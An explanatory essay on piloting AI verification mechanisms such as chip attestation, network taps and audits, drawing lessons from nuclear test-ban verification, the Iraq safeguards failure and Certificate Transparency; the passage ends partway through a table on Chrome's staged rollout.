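# Piloting AI verification mechanisms narrowly before relying on them broadly

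## What AI verification is and what a pilot of it would test

AI verification means checking, from outside, what an AI developer or data centre owner says about its systems, such as where its chips are, what they compute and how safe its models are. A government might want it for a treaty, a regulator for a domestic law, or a customer for a contract. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines verification between states as any process that lets the members of an agreement judge whether the others are keeping to it. A verification mechanism is a tool or procedure for this, such as an inspection, a sensor or a signed record from a chip. Most of the technical mechanisms are new, which raises the question of whether to try them in limited settings before laws, treaties or buyers depend on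 them.

Suppose a company tells a regulator that the chips in one of its data centres run only a model the regulator has approved. The company is the operator, whose statement is being checked, and the regulator is the checker (technical papers often call them the Prover and the Verifier). The operator knows whether the statement is true, and it gains if a false one passes, since it could run a stronger model while its competitors hold back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives three reasons why questioning the company's public chatbot would not be an adequate check. Public products reveal nothing about systems the company runs only for itself. A dishonest operator might recognise the test from the prompts' wording or the internet address they came from, and fake the answers. Finally, a model's behaviour does not reveal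 its training history.

On-site inspection is better, though an operator can stage what the inspector sees. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, allegedly stood in for machines that had already left for China, and that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers would have noticed nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to check people's credentials against a list submitted beforehand.

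The word "only" makes the company's statement hard to verify. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to prove it lacks one. The usual approach is for operators to declare their facilities and workloads, and for checkers to look for omissions. Because computing power is finite, the more of it the declared work accounts for, the less remains for anything hidden. Baker and colleagues divide this into four checks: that the declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centre exists. A violator will target the easiest check to beat, so the whole system is roughly as effective as its weakest check. A successful trial of one check doesn't show that the other three work.

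### Three families of mechanism

Many AI verification mechanisms have been proposed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms for a single kind of rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and counts up to a hundred in one proposal. Most mechanisms belong to one of three families, with some overlap.

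Checks on chips cover where the hardware is and what it computes. To check location, a checker can time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server nearby, or send someone to read serial numbers. One way to check the workload is attestation, a signed statement the hardware produces about what it is, where it is or what it is running. Attestation depends on trusted hardware, a chip with a protected area that its owner should be unable to read or alter. Another way is recomputation, in which the checker repeats a sample of the declared computation and sees whether it gives the recorded result.

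Audits of companies and models rely on people. Auditors read documents, interview staff, run safety tests on a model and give employees a protected way to report breaches. Large violations are harder to hide from such audits because they need many people's help. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors credited in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's Gemini paper. They also warn that this protection weakens as AI takes over engineering work and fewer people need to know about a violation.

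Continuous monitoring leaves devices in place to record what happens between visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the data, and sends it to the checker, while the operator stores the data itself. Later, the checker picks hashes at random and requires the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where it is examined. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random picks will select at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 picks will select at least one of them about 96% of the time, however much traffic the data centre carries.

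That formula gives the chance of drawing a false record. To recognise the record as false, the checker must then replay the computation accurately, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave to other work. The scheme also assumes that the taps cover every cable. Their device is only a design so far. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest sum for parts.

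### Trial and reliance

Any of these mechanisms can make two kinds of error. A missed violation is a breach that the mechanism fails to flag, as when a company trains a forbidden model overnight and the sensors register nothing unusual. A false alarm is a flag raised on an operator who is complying, perhaps because ageing equipment draws more power than the declared work should need. How much either error matters depends on reliance, which means using the mechanism's result to settle a decision that would otherwise need other evidence. A regulator relies on the monitor if it renews a licence because the monitor reported no problem, without sending an inspector. If the regulator files the monitor's output and inspects anyway, a wrong result does little harm, and the regulator may learn from it.

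Two questions separate the various kinds of trial: whether the conditions are real, and whether any decision depends on the verdict.

| Form of trial | Are conditions real? | Does a decision depend on the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | No; the builders choose the equipment and the workload | No |
| Pilot | Yes, in a limited setting | The overall result informs a decision about wider use; single verdicts may or may not count |
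| Shadow running | Yes | Not yet; the checker only records the verdicts |
| Staged rollout | Yes | Yes, for a group that grows step by step |
| Regulatory sandbox | Yes, but selected firms work under adjusted rules for a limited time | Sometimes, within the scheme |

A sandbox usually tests a firm's product, so it tests a verification mechanism only if someone builds the mechanism into the scheme. A pilot can, and often should, include a period of shadow running so that the checker can compare the new method's verdicts with the old method's.

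Writers use "demonstration" and "pilot" loosely. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have tried a way to run safety tests on a private model. The parties inspected the test code together and then ran it on data that each wanted to keep from the others. They used confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets agreed code process secret data and release only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls the exercise a demonstration and, a little later, a pilot; Baker and colleagues call it a pilot programme. Real organisations took part with real secrets, but neither account mentions a decision that depended on the outcome. Harack's view of whether to rely on the approach varies with the stakes. He thinks it could work at scale today for ordinary commercial models, but he would not count on current confidential computing to withstand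 a determined effort by the United States or China to break it.

### What a pilot can measure

Baker and colleagues used published work and 18 expert interviews to judge each mechanism on its effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and speed of setup. A pilot could replace many of those judgements with observations.

Missed violations are the hardest to count. A volunteer with nothing to hide will produce a clean record whether or not the mechanism works, so the organisers have to plant breaches without telling the people who read the verdicts. False alarms are easier to count, provided the organisers have independent reason to believe that the operator is complying. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Power sensors, for instance, infer a chip's activity from outside, and a small undeclared workload can fall within their margin of error. A tighter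 threshold catches more of these workloads but also flags more honest operators. Only data from working data centres can show how severe this trade-off is.

The cost of verification depends on how precise it must be. For narrow margins of error, Baker and colleagues think that every AI chip in a data centre may need its own sensor or network tap, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Using one per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. A pilot can measure the cost of both arrangements and how much the equipment slows the operator's normal work.

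Evidence of compliance may also expose secrets such as model designs, customer data or military uses, a conflict that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. In a pilot, the operator can examine what information actually left the building. This is fairly direct in the Cankaya design, where a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the checker.

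Disputes over access rarely arise in a laboratory, because the people building the verification mechanism own the premises. In the field, somebody has to decide which rooms an inspector may enter and what happens after a refusal or an unclear reading. Baker and colleagues suggest an escalating series of responses, from a request for clarification through focused investigation to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Inspectors could rehearse at least the first steps in a pilot. A pilot would also reveal more mundane obstacles, such as missing records. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a list of the chips that should be there, and the US export-control agency's existing records show cumulative shipments rather than which chips are in a given building today.

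A pilot needs a red team to test how the mechanism behaves under attack. The team's job is to defeat the mechanism and so find its weaknesses before an adversary does. Researchers on small budgets have more than once broken the security features of leading chips, yet hardware academics told Baker and colleagues that manufacturers rarely engage the best outside laboratories to attack their products. Without a red team, a pilot measures how the mechanism performs among people who want it to succeed, not against a state or company with a great deal to gain from cheating.

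### Who proposes piloting, and why

Baker and colleagues make the fullest case, sorting the options into six layers. Three are technical and consist of security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself, and using several together would compensate for failures in any one. The human layers could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched group of violators. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research closes a list of gaps.

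Some of the gaps are basic. For chips, the field lacks openly vetted security designs and a reliable way to check that a finished chip matches its blueprint. For network taps, it lacks small computing clusters that both sides can guard and software that can establish from captured traffic that a cluster ran only the claimed workload. For sensors, it needs better estimates of how much power a given workload should draw, tamper-proof enclosures, and tests for code or data designed to defeat recomputation. Every technical layer also needs money, pilot programmes and red teaming. Baker and colleagues found that most of these specific problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

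They conclude that states cannot have confidence in the technical layers until that work advances. They put initial development and pilots first, then red teaming by intelligence agencies or through an international contest, then manufacture and adoption. They chose this order because the organisations able to do the later steps have little time to spare. This is a sensible reason for the schedule, but only past cases can show whether pilots find the flaws that matter.

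Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the timetable. They estimate that a "crash program" could make a handful of important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that sturdier systems covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. They still favour starting gradually and revising, since verification mechanisms often have flaws at first. A treaty might initially exempt a few sites, or let operators submit encrypted records and open them after a delay that shortens over the years. They treat the level of certainty a checker needs as a political choice. A flawless system that covers 80% of a country's chips may or may not be good enough, depending on what the agreement is for. A pilot can estimate how often a system would miss violations, but it can't settle whether that rate is acceptable.

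Other specialists doubt that the technical part will work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates for hardware checks between rival states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The board would begin with simpler techniques such as self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting with US export controls on AI chips, where a law and an enforcement agency already exist and mechanisms could be shown to work before broader AI agreements need them. Enforcement officers would presumably act on what they found, so this would be small-scale reliance more than shadow running.

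By contrast, a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would establish the agreement first and then have a treaty body develop better verification mechanisms, partly because changes in AI could undermine any method fixed in advance. Its commentary describes verification research as being at an early stage.

One worry is that careful trials take more time than AI progress allows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers during which computing power keeps doubling every six months. In its illustrative numbers, the time the trailing country would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six by month 24, so the longer the parties wait, the more monitoring they need to deter a secret effort.

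## Nuclear verification: field trials before test-ban treaties, and the failure in Iraq

Nuclear arms control has the longest record both of states testing verification mechanisms and of states relying on mechanisms that nobody had tested against the right problem. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts over a dozen international agreements with verification requirements across more than fifty years. Before test-ban treaties took effect, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions on site, and seismologists from dozens of countries ran trials of a worldwide monitoring network. In Iraq, inspectors checked what the government had declared and missed an undeclared weapons programme.

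### The 150-kiloton dispute

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). From 31 March 1976, it prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side would check the other by "national technical means", meaning its own sensors, satellites and other intelligence. In practice, the United States relied mainly on seismometers outside the Soviet Union.

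To estimate an explosion's yield from far away, analysts calculate a magnitude from the size of the seismic waves and convert it into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes 1991) gives the formula for the main Soviet test area in Kazakhstan as roughly *m* = 4.48 + 0.79 log *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons.

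The formula for estimating an explosion's yield from its seismic waves depends on the rock they pass through. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the rock under Kazakhstan lets them through, so a Soviet explosion looked larger on a distant seismometer than an American one of the same yield. The United States had built its formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and American scientists knew by the mid-1960s that it did not work well elsewhere. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that analysts using the Nevada formula estimated an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons.

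As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The next year, the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to make sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests. Sykes puts the difference between Nevada and part of the Soviet site at about 0.35 magnitude units. By his formula, correcting for half of that would still overstate every yield by about two-thirds, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would be estimated at about 167. The panel had reduced the risk of missing violations by accepting more false alarms, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

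Sykes later recalculated the yields with better data. His estimates for five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 were above the 150-kiloton limit, the largest at 170, but he judged all of them consistent with compliance given the remaining error. He could not rule out that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit by 10% or less.

The treaty's original protocol required each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area, which would have let both recalibrate their formulas. But the United States did not ratify, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Without ratification, neither side had to share the data that might have settled those doubts. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

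Officials also disagreed about random error. American officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this accurate enough, but the Reagan administration did not. Its witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more, so no government could count on the error to help it. Lamb (1988), a physicist at the University of Illinois, calculates in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that the chance of two such tests both being measured at 150 or less is 1 in 1,600.

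That last figure assumes that the errors are independent. If they are, combining measurements from three types of seismic wave, each accurate to a factor of two, also reduces the uncertainty, to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the measurements share, such as a wrong correction for the rock. Only explosions of known yield at the Soviet site could correct such an error.

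### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismometers with CORRTEX, one of several "hydrodynamic" methods. In the first moments after an underground explosion, the shock wave is so strong that the surrounding rock behaves like a fluid, and the wave's speed depends on the yield. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. Seismic methods measure the elastic waves that the shock wave later becomes. These usually carry less than 5% of the explosion's energy but can travel thousands of kilometres.

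CORRTEX therefore requires access to the test site, knowledge of the rock and a say in how the tester places the bomb. It is also sensitive to small mistakes. According to van der Vink and Paine, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons when the yield is near 150. Officials nevertheless promoted the method as a "direct" measurement, free of the bias that affected seismology. Lamb rejects this. Both methods infer the yield from a signal that has passed through rock, and both are open to systematic error. (Chemical analysis of the debris is another way to estimate yield, but it can also reveal how the bomb works, so negotiators usually left it out.)

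In 1986 the administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. It based the figure on four experiments in Nevada with the cable in a separate hole, and limited the prediction to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock that American testers already knew. Van der Vink and Paine complain that officials often left out the condition about rock in public. Lamb expected seismic methods to be equally accurate after calibration at the Soviet site.

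At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try the methods on each other's territory. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the trials were meant to make it easier to agree on verification measures for the 1974 treaty. Each country would set off one explosion between 100 and 150 kilotons and let the other measure it on site, using both the hydrodynamic and seismic methods. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The two sides also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site.

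Both governments kept the official results secret, so the public figures come from press reports. According to the *New York Times*, as cited by Sykes, the American team's cable measurement of the Soviet explosion was 115 kilotons and the Soviet team's was 122. The two differ by only about 6%, and Sykes and a colleague found them consistent with their own seismic estimates.

The Nevada test produced a more awkward result. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. The State Department announced that the test had conformed to the treaty, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had put it at 140. If those numbers are right, CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred, had raised a false alarm against the United States. Van der Vink and Paine point out that it had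 still performed within its stated margin of error. Any method with a 30% error will sometimes measure a legal 140-kiloton test as over the limit, and a government that means to act on single readings has to allow for this beforehand.

The protocol negotiators completed in 1990 used methods both sides had rehearsed. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other party could use the hydrodynamic method, seismic stations inside the tester's country, or both. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site and check the data it had received about the rock and the layout. Above 50 kilotons, however, it had to choose between this inspection and the hydrodynamic method.

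Several clauses made the experiment routine. In each of the first five years, a party could measure two of the other's largest tests even if none was planned to exceed 50 kilotons, partly to improve its own distant monitoring. The same right applied for five years at any new test site. If the tester placed a bomb in an unusual layout, the other side could demand a reference test in a standard one. The drafters evidently did not expect a calibration from one place to hold in another.

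The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American teams never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

It is still debatable whether the experiment was needed. The archived web history *Joint Verification Experiment*, which covers cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories, credits it with making ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought its main result was personal contact with American physicists rather than any monitoring procedure. Van der Vink and Paine consider it a detour, because CORRTEX requires a hole next to the bomb and advance knowledge of the test's time and place, so it can't detect secret tests under a complete ban. They quote a former Pentagon official who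 wrote that some colleagues saw this as an advantage, because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a complete ban.

Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic stations around the Soviet site in 1986, so he had a stake in the dispute. But his and van der Vink's account of the White House's conduct is hard to dismiss. The White House rejected a congressional proposal for twelve American seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. A pilot can serve as an excuse for delay when the people running it choose a mechanism that doesn't suit the agreement others want.

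### Rehearsing a worldwide network

Under a complete test ban, verifiers must detect a small explosion anywhere on Earth and tell it apart from an earthquake. Experts meeting in Geneva in 1958 discussed a British design for 160 to 170 control posts on land. They expected it to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, leaving the rest for inspectors to visit. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work, recalls that Soviet experts thought this would mean about 20 inspections a year and American experts about 100. Nobody built the network, so neither estimate was tested.

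In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing body, the Group of Scientific Experts, to specify a network of seismic stations, its communication links and the centres that would analyse its data. Two Swedish researchers had pressed for it after concluding that occasional expert meetings would never produce anything concrete. The Group's first trials, in 1978, were modest even for the time. Analysts at each station read arrival times and wave sizes off the seismogram by eye and sent them by telex over the weather services' network at about 80 bits per second. The Group called these summaries Level I data. The full recordings, called Level II data, were far larger, and centres would request them only for events of particular interest.

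Three large tests followed. The first ran from 15 October to 15 December 1984 (North and Basham, 1985, *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts (GSE)*). Stations in 37 countries sent Level I data, and experimental centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm combined them into lists of events. The Group of Scientific Experts afterwards described the results and lessons in a report adopted by consensus. According to a technical report by Campanella, Israelsson and colleagues (1986), evaluations of one data centre's performance in the test led to improvements there.

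A centre that receives only summaries cannot check whether an analyst misread the recordings. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the recordings too, and a year later the Group of Scientific Experts agreed to build its second test around them. During that test in 1991, satellite links carried about 3.1 megabytes a day, and a centre in Canberra joined the other three. The decision to have several centres was as much political as technical. In the late 1970s some delegates had argued that one centre was scientifically sufficient, while the Soviet Union wanted more.

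For the third test, which began full operation in January 1995, the Group switched to a single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, and *GSETT 3* (1994), an advance outline, described an "operationally realistic" trial. More than 50 countries ran stations, supplied data or sent staff. The engineers added functions every few months, and the centre eventually received data from over 200 facilities, including sensors for underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. By the time the centre closed in February 2000, its analysts had published reviewed bulletins covering 99,212 events.

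Console names few specific faults, so the clearest evidence of what the Group found wanting is in the changes it made. It moved from summaries to full recordings, from four centres to one, and from data on request to data in real time. The third test also allowed an outside check. *A comparison of the NORSAR array monthly bulletin* (1995) sets the test's list of events beside a separate list from a large Norwegian seismic array. Comparing two independent lists is a practical way to look for missed events when nobody knows the true number.

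When governments were finally ready to negotiate a complete ban, the Conference on Disarmament told its negotiators to take the Group's work into account. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, while the Group's third test was still running, and its protocol lists 50 primary seismic stations. The prototype centre then passed its software to a permanent one in Vienna in a series of releases that ended in 2002, so the final system developed from the pilot. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) also credits the Group with keeping the idea of a ban alive politically when governments had little or no interest in one. Unlike the CORRTEX experiments, the Group's tests covered the mechanism that a complete ban would need.

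However, the Group's tests had a large blind spot, since the events were mostly natural earthquakes and every participant wanted the network to succeed. A state planning a secret test might set off the bomb in a large cavity in underground salt, which muffles the signal. By Sykes's figures, a one-kiloton explosion packed tightly in salt has a magnitude of 4.46 in the regions he studied, while the same explosion in a big enough cavity has a magnitude of 2.61. Because the scale is logarithmic, the waves are about 70 times smaller. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment considered such evasion in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* and, Sykes reports, concluded that no method of evading a good network was credible above ten kilotons. This is reassuring for large tests, but it rests on geology, engineering and a few old explosions, because the Group's tests did not include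 a red team trying to hide an explosion.

Testing could not secure the remaining ratifications either. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and it has still not entered into force, according to CTBTO (2026), the annual report of the organisation that runs the network. The sensors operate and governments receive the data, but the on-site inspections that could settle a doubtful signal are unavailable until the treaty is in force. For thirty years, this has been close to shadow running on a global scale.

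### Iraq

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under the original system of checks, known as safeguards, a state declared its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compared the declaration with what they found (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The inspectors took samples and used seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

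Iraq had accepted these safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material where Iraq said it was. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency far wider powers to search the country. Its inspectors then uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium for weapons, much of it using electromagnetic separators. Some of the work was done at sites Iraq had never declared, and some in other buildings at Tuwaitha, near the ones inspectors had been visiting.

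The measurements had mostly worked. Inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and governments took the results as evidence that it was also complete. More checks of the same kind would not have helped. Random sampling, like that proposed for data-centre records, can find false items only among those declared, so it cannot detect a violation that lies entirely outside the declaration, however many items inspectors sample.

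A pilot of inspections at Tuwaitha in the 1980s would very probably have gone well. Organisers could have counted seals, timed inspections, planted discrepancies in the accounts to see whether inspectors noticed, and reported a high success rate while the weapons programme continued in buildings the trial did not cover. To find this gap, they would have had to let a red team hide an entire facility and then check whether anything in the system would lead an inspector to it.

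Baker's review suggests that Iraq was part of a pattern. He finds that safeguards built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes concerned all came to light or ended before producing a weapon. Iraq came close enough to building one to frighten policymakers into large reforms. A US government report had warned of this basic weakness in 1946, saying that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments otherwise remained free to exploit atomic energy as they liked.

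The agency responded with Programme 93+2, named for its start in 1993 and its goal of producing proposals within two years. This time it tried new measures in the field, in countries that volunteered to host the trials, before asking states to accept them as obligations. In one technique, inspectors wiped surfaces in and around buildings and sent the cloths to laboratories, which looked for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium that did not fit the declared work. Other trials covered broader declarations and access to more places.

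The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the measures that its existing legal powers allowed, and put those that needed new powers into the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that accept an Additional Protocol also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, and it is politically much easier for the agency to visit a suspect site. To find such sites, the agency combines its own information with tips from national intelligence services, which are separate from the state's own account.

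The trials could show that the sampling worked, what it cost and whether hosts would tolerate the access. They were a weaker test of whether inspectors could detect a determined violator, because the volunteers were presumably not building bombs in secret. Baker finds no known major failure in the strengthened system, but he also counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations across the strongest nuclear verification systems. Undetected violations would not appear in that record. An Additional Protocol also applies only to states that agree to it, and a state that plans to cheat has reason to refuse.

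### How far the comparison with AI holds

Baker draws an optimistic lesson from this history. Like nuclear verification, verifying AI agreements would have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, withstand well-funded adversaries and keep track of equipment with peaceful uses. He limits his argument to training models on very large numbers of specialised chips, with verification mechanisms built into the chips. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control has managed. In one of his precedents, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and disclosing the location of a data centre seems manageable by comparison.

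The physics is less favourable for AI verification than for nuclear verification. Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, and obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Seismometers on other continents can detect a nuclear explosion. Chips draw power and give off heat, but they do so for permitted work as well, and a forbidden training run differs from a legal one mostly in its code and data. AI inspectors are therefore in much the same position as the CORRTEX teams, who needed the host's permission, on-site equipment and reliable information about the surroundings.

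Calibration would also be a recurring problem. The same power reading may indicate different workloads on different types of chip, just as the same seismic magnitude indicated different explosive yields in Kazakhstan and Nevada. The 1990 protocol's solution would work well here too. Verifiers would measure again at every new site and require a reference run whenever the operator used an unusual set-up. But the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same throughout the sixteen-year dispute, while data centres replace their chips every few years, so a pilot's results would become outdated much sooner.

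Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Of three that she discusses in detail, she rates a shared database of public information about AI development as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium. She gives a low rating to a full hardware inventory for each data centre, the counterpart to the agency's itemised lists of nuclear material, because it needs an international body with the power to demand one.

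Her ranking is sensible about what could start soon, but the inventory most closely resembles what the agency already had in Iraq. Even a perfect inventory would leave out undeclared chips. The public database has gaps, but it draws on evidence that the operator did not choose to supply, and the agency already uses open sources to check what states tell it.

The Threshold Treaty took sixteen years to go from signature to entry into force, and the Group of Scientific Experts worked for twenty years before a comprehensive treaty existed. Most of that time went to disputes within and between governments and to waiting for better communications, not to trials. The second joint explosion came nine months after the Washington summit, and the 1984 seismic test lasted two months. A determined group of states could probably run comparable AI trials in a year or two, which fits the more hopeful estimates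 in the previous section.

The superpowers could also safely wait because modest cheating would have gained them little. After signing the Threshold Treaty, both were free to test large new warheads until its limit took effect. The head of one American weapons laboratory later testified that the United States had collected enough data in that period to certify its next generation of warheads, and assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. States in an AI agreement may have no such margin of safety if computing power keeps growing while they deliberate.

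Baker advises beginning with a limited verification system whose legal powers can expand quickly once there is political will. He notes that each of the strongest nuclear systems replaced a weaker one, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He adds that states learn from the early, low-stakes version that they can tolerate inspection. The risk, as Iraq shows, is that governments may treat a clean report from the limited system as if it covered the whole country. Iraq also shows why states should agree at the outset to let the system's powers expand. Even after inspectors had found the separators, the agency took six years to get the Additional Protocol approved, and each state still had to decide whether to accept it.

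## Public logs of website certificates: a check made compulsory in stages

In the early 2010s the web had a weakness similar to the one in Iraq. A browser could check the certificate a website showed it, but nobody had a complete list of certificates, so a false one could go unnoticed. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, closes much of that gap. Engineers at Google published the design in 2013, and between 2015 and 2018 the company's Chrome browser began requiring logging for one group of certificates after another.

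### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

A website certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. When someone visits a bank's website, the bank's server sends its certificate, and the browser checks that it was signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that confirms that whoever requests a certificate controls the address. Browsers come with a long list of authorities they accept, and any authority on the list can usually issue a certificate for any website. The browser can't tell from the signature whether the bank asked for the certificate. Browser makers depended on the authorities' own controls, and on audits of them, for assurance that it had.

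An intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip*, the official investigation by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed one that covered Google's sites. By the time someone posted that certificate publicly on 28 August, attackers had been using it for weeks to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

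The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not tell whether there were more. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on servers the intruder controlled, so a lack of suspicious entries did not prove that there were no others. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds that DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the government about the attack, which led to its bankruptcy.

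### How the logs work

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed an experimental protocol in which authorities publish every certificate in logs that anyone can read. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version to one or more logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, commonly 24 hours. The authority normally puts the receipts inside the finished certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that arrives without enough of them. Website owners, researchers and security companies run monitors, which are programs that search new log entries for certificates nobody requested.

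The log's operator must not be able to remove or alter an entry later. The log computes a hash of every certificate, then hashes those hashes in pairs until a single "root" hash remains, which it signs and publishes. Any change to an old certificate would change the root. To prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's, the operator supplies a short list of intermediate hashes, at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 for *n* certificates, or 27 for 65 million. Anyone who compares the signed roots can prove that an operator has shown different versions of the log to different people.

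The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate; they only give the rightful owner a chance to notice it. Browsers check the signature on a receipt but generally don't verify that the log added the certificate as promised. Chrome compensated by requiring between two and five receipts, with at least one from a log run by Google and one from a log run by somebody else, so that hiding a certificate would require at least two logs to be compromised or run dishonestly. In *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, written when Firefox adopted the system in 2025, Mozilla engineer Keeler (2025) did not dispute the criticism that the design is complicated for the fairly weak security it provides in practice, but still considered it useful.

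### Four stages in Chrome

The dates of the three compulsory stages come from Google's *Certificate Transparency*, the documentation for Chrome's developers.

| Date | Certificates covered | Consequence of not logging |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | None; the design is public and logging is voluntary | None |
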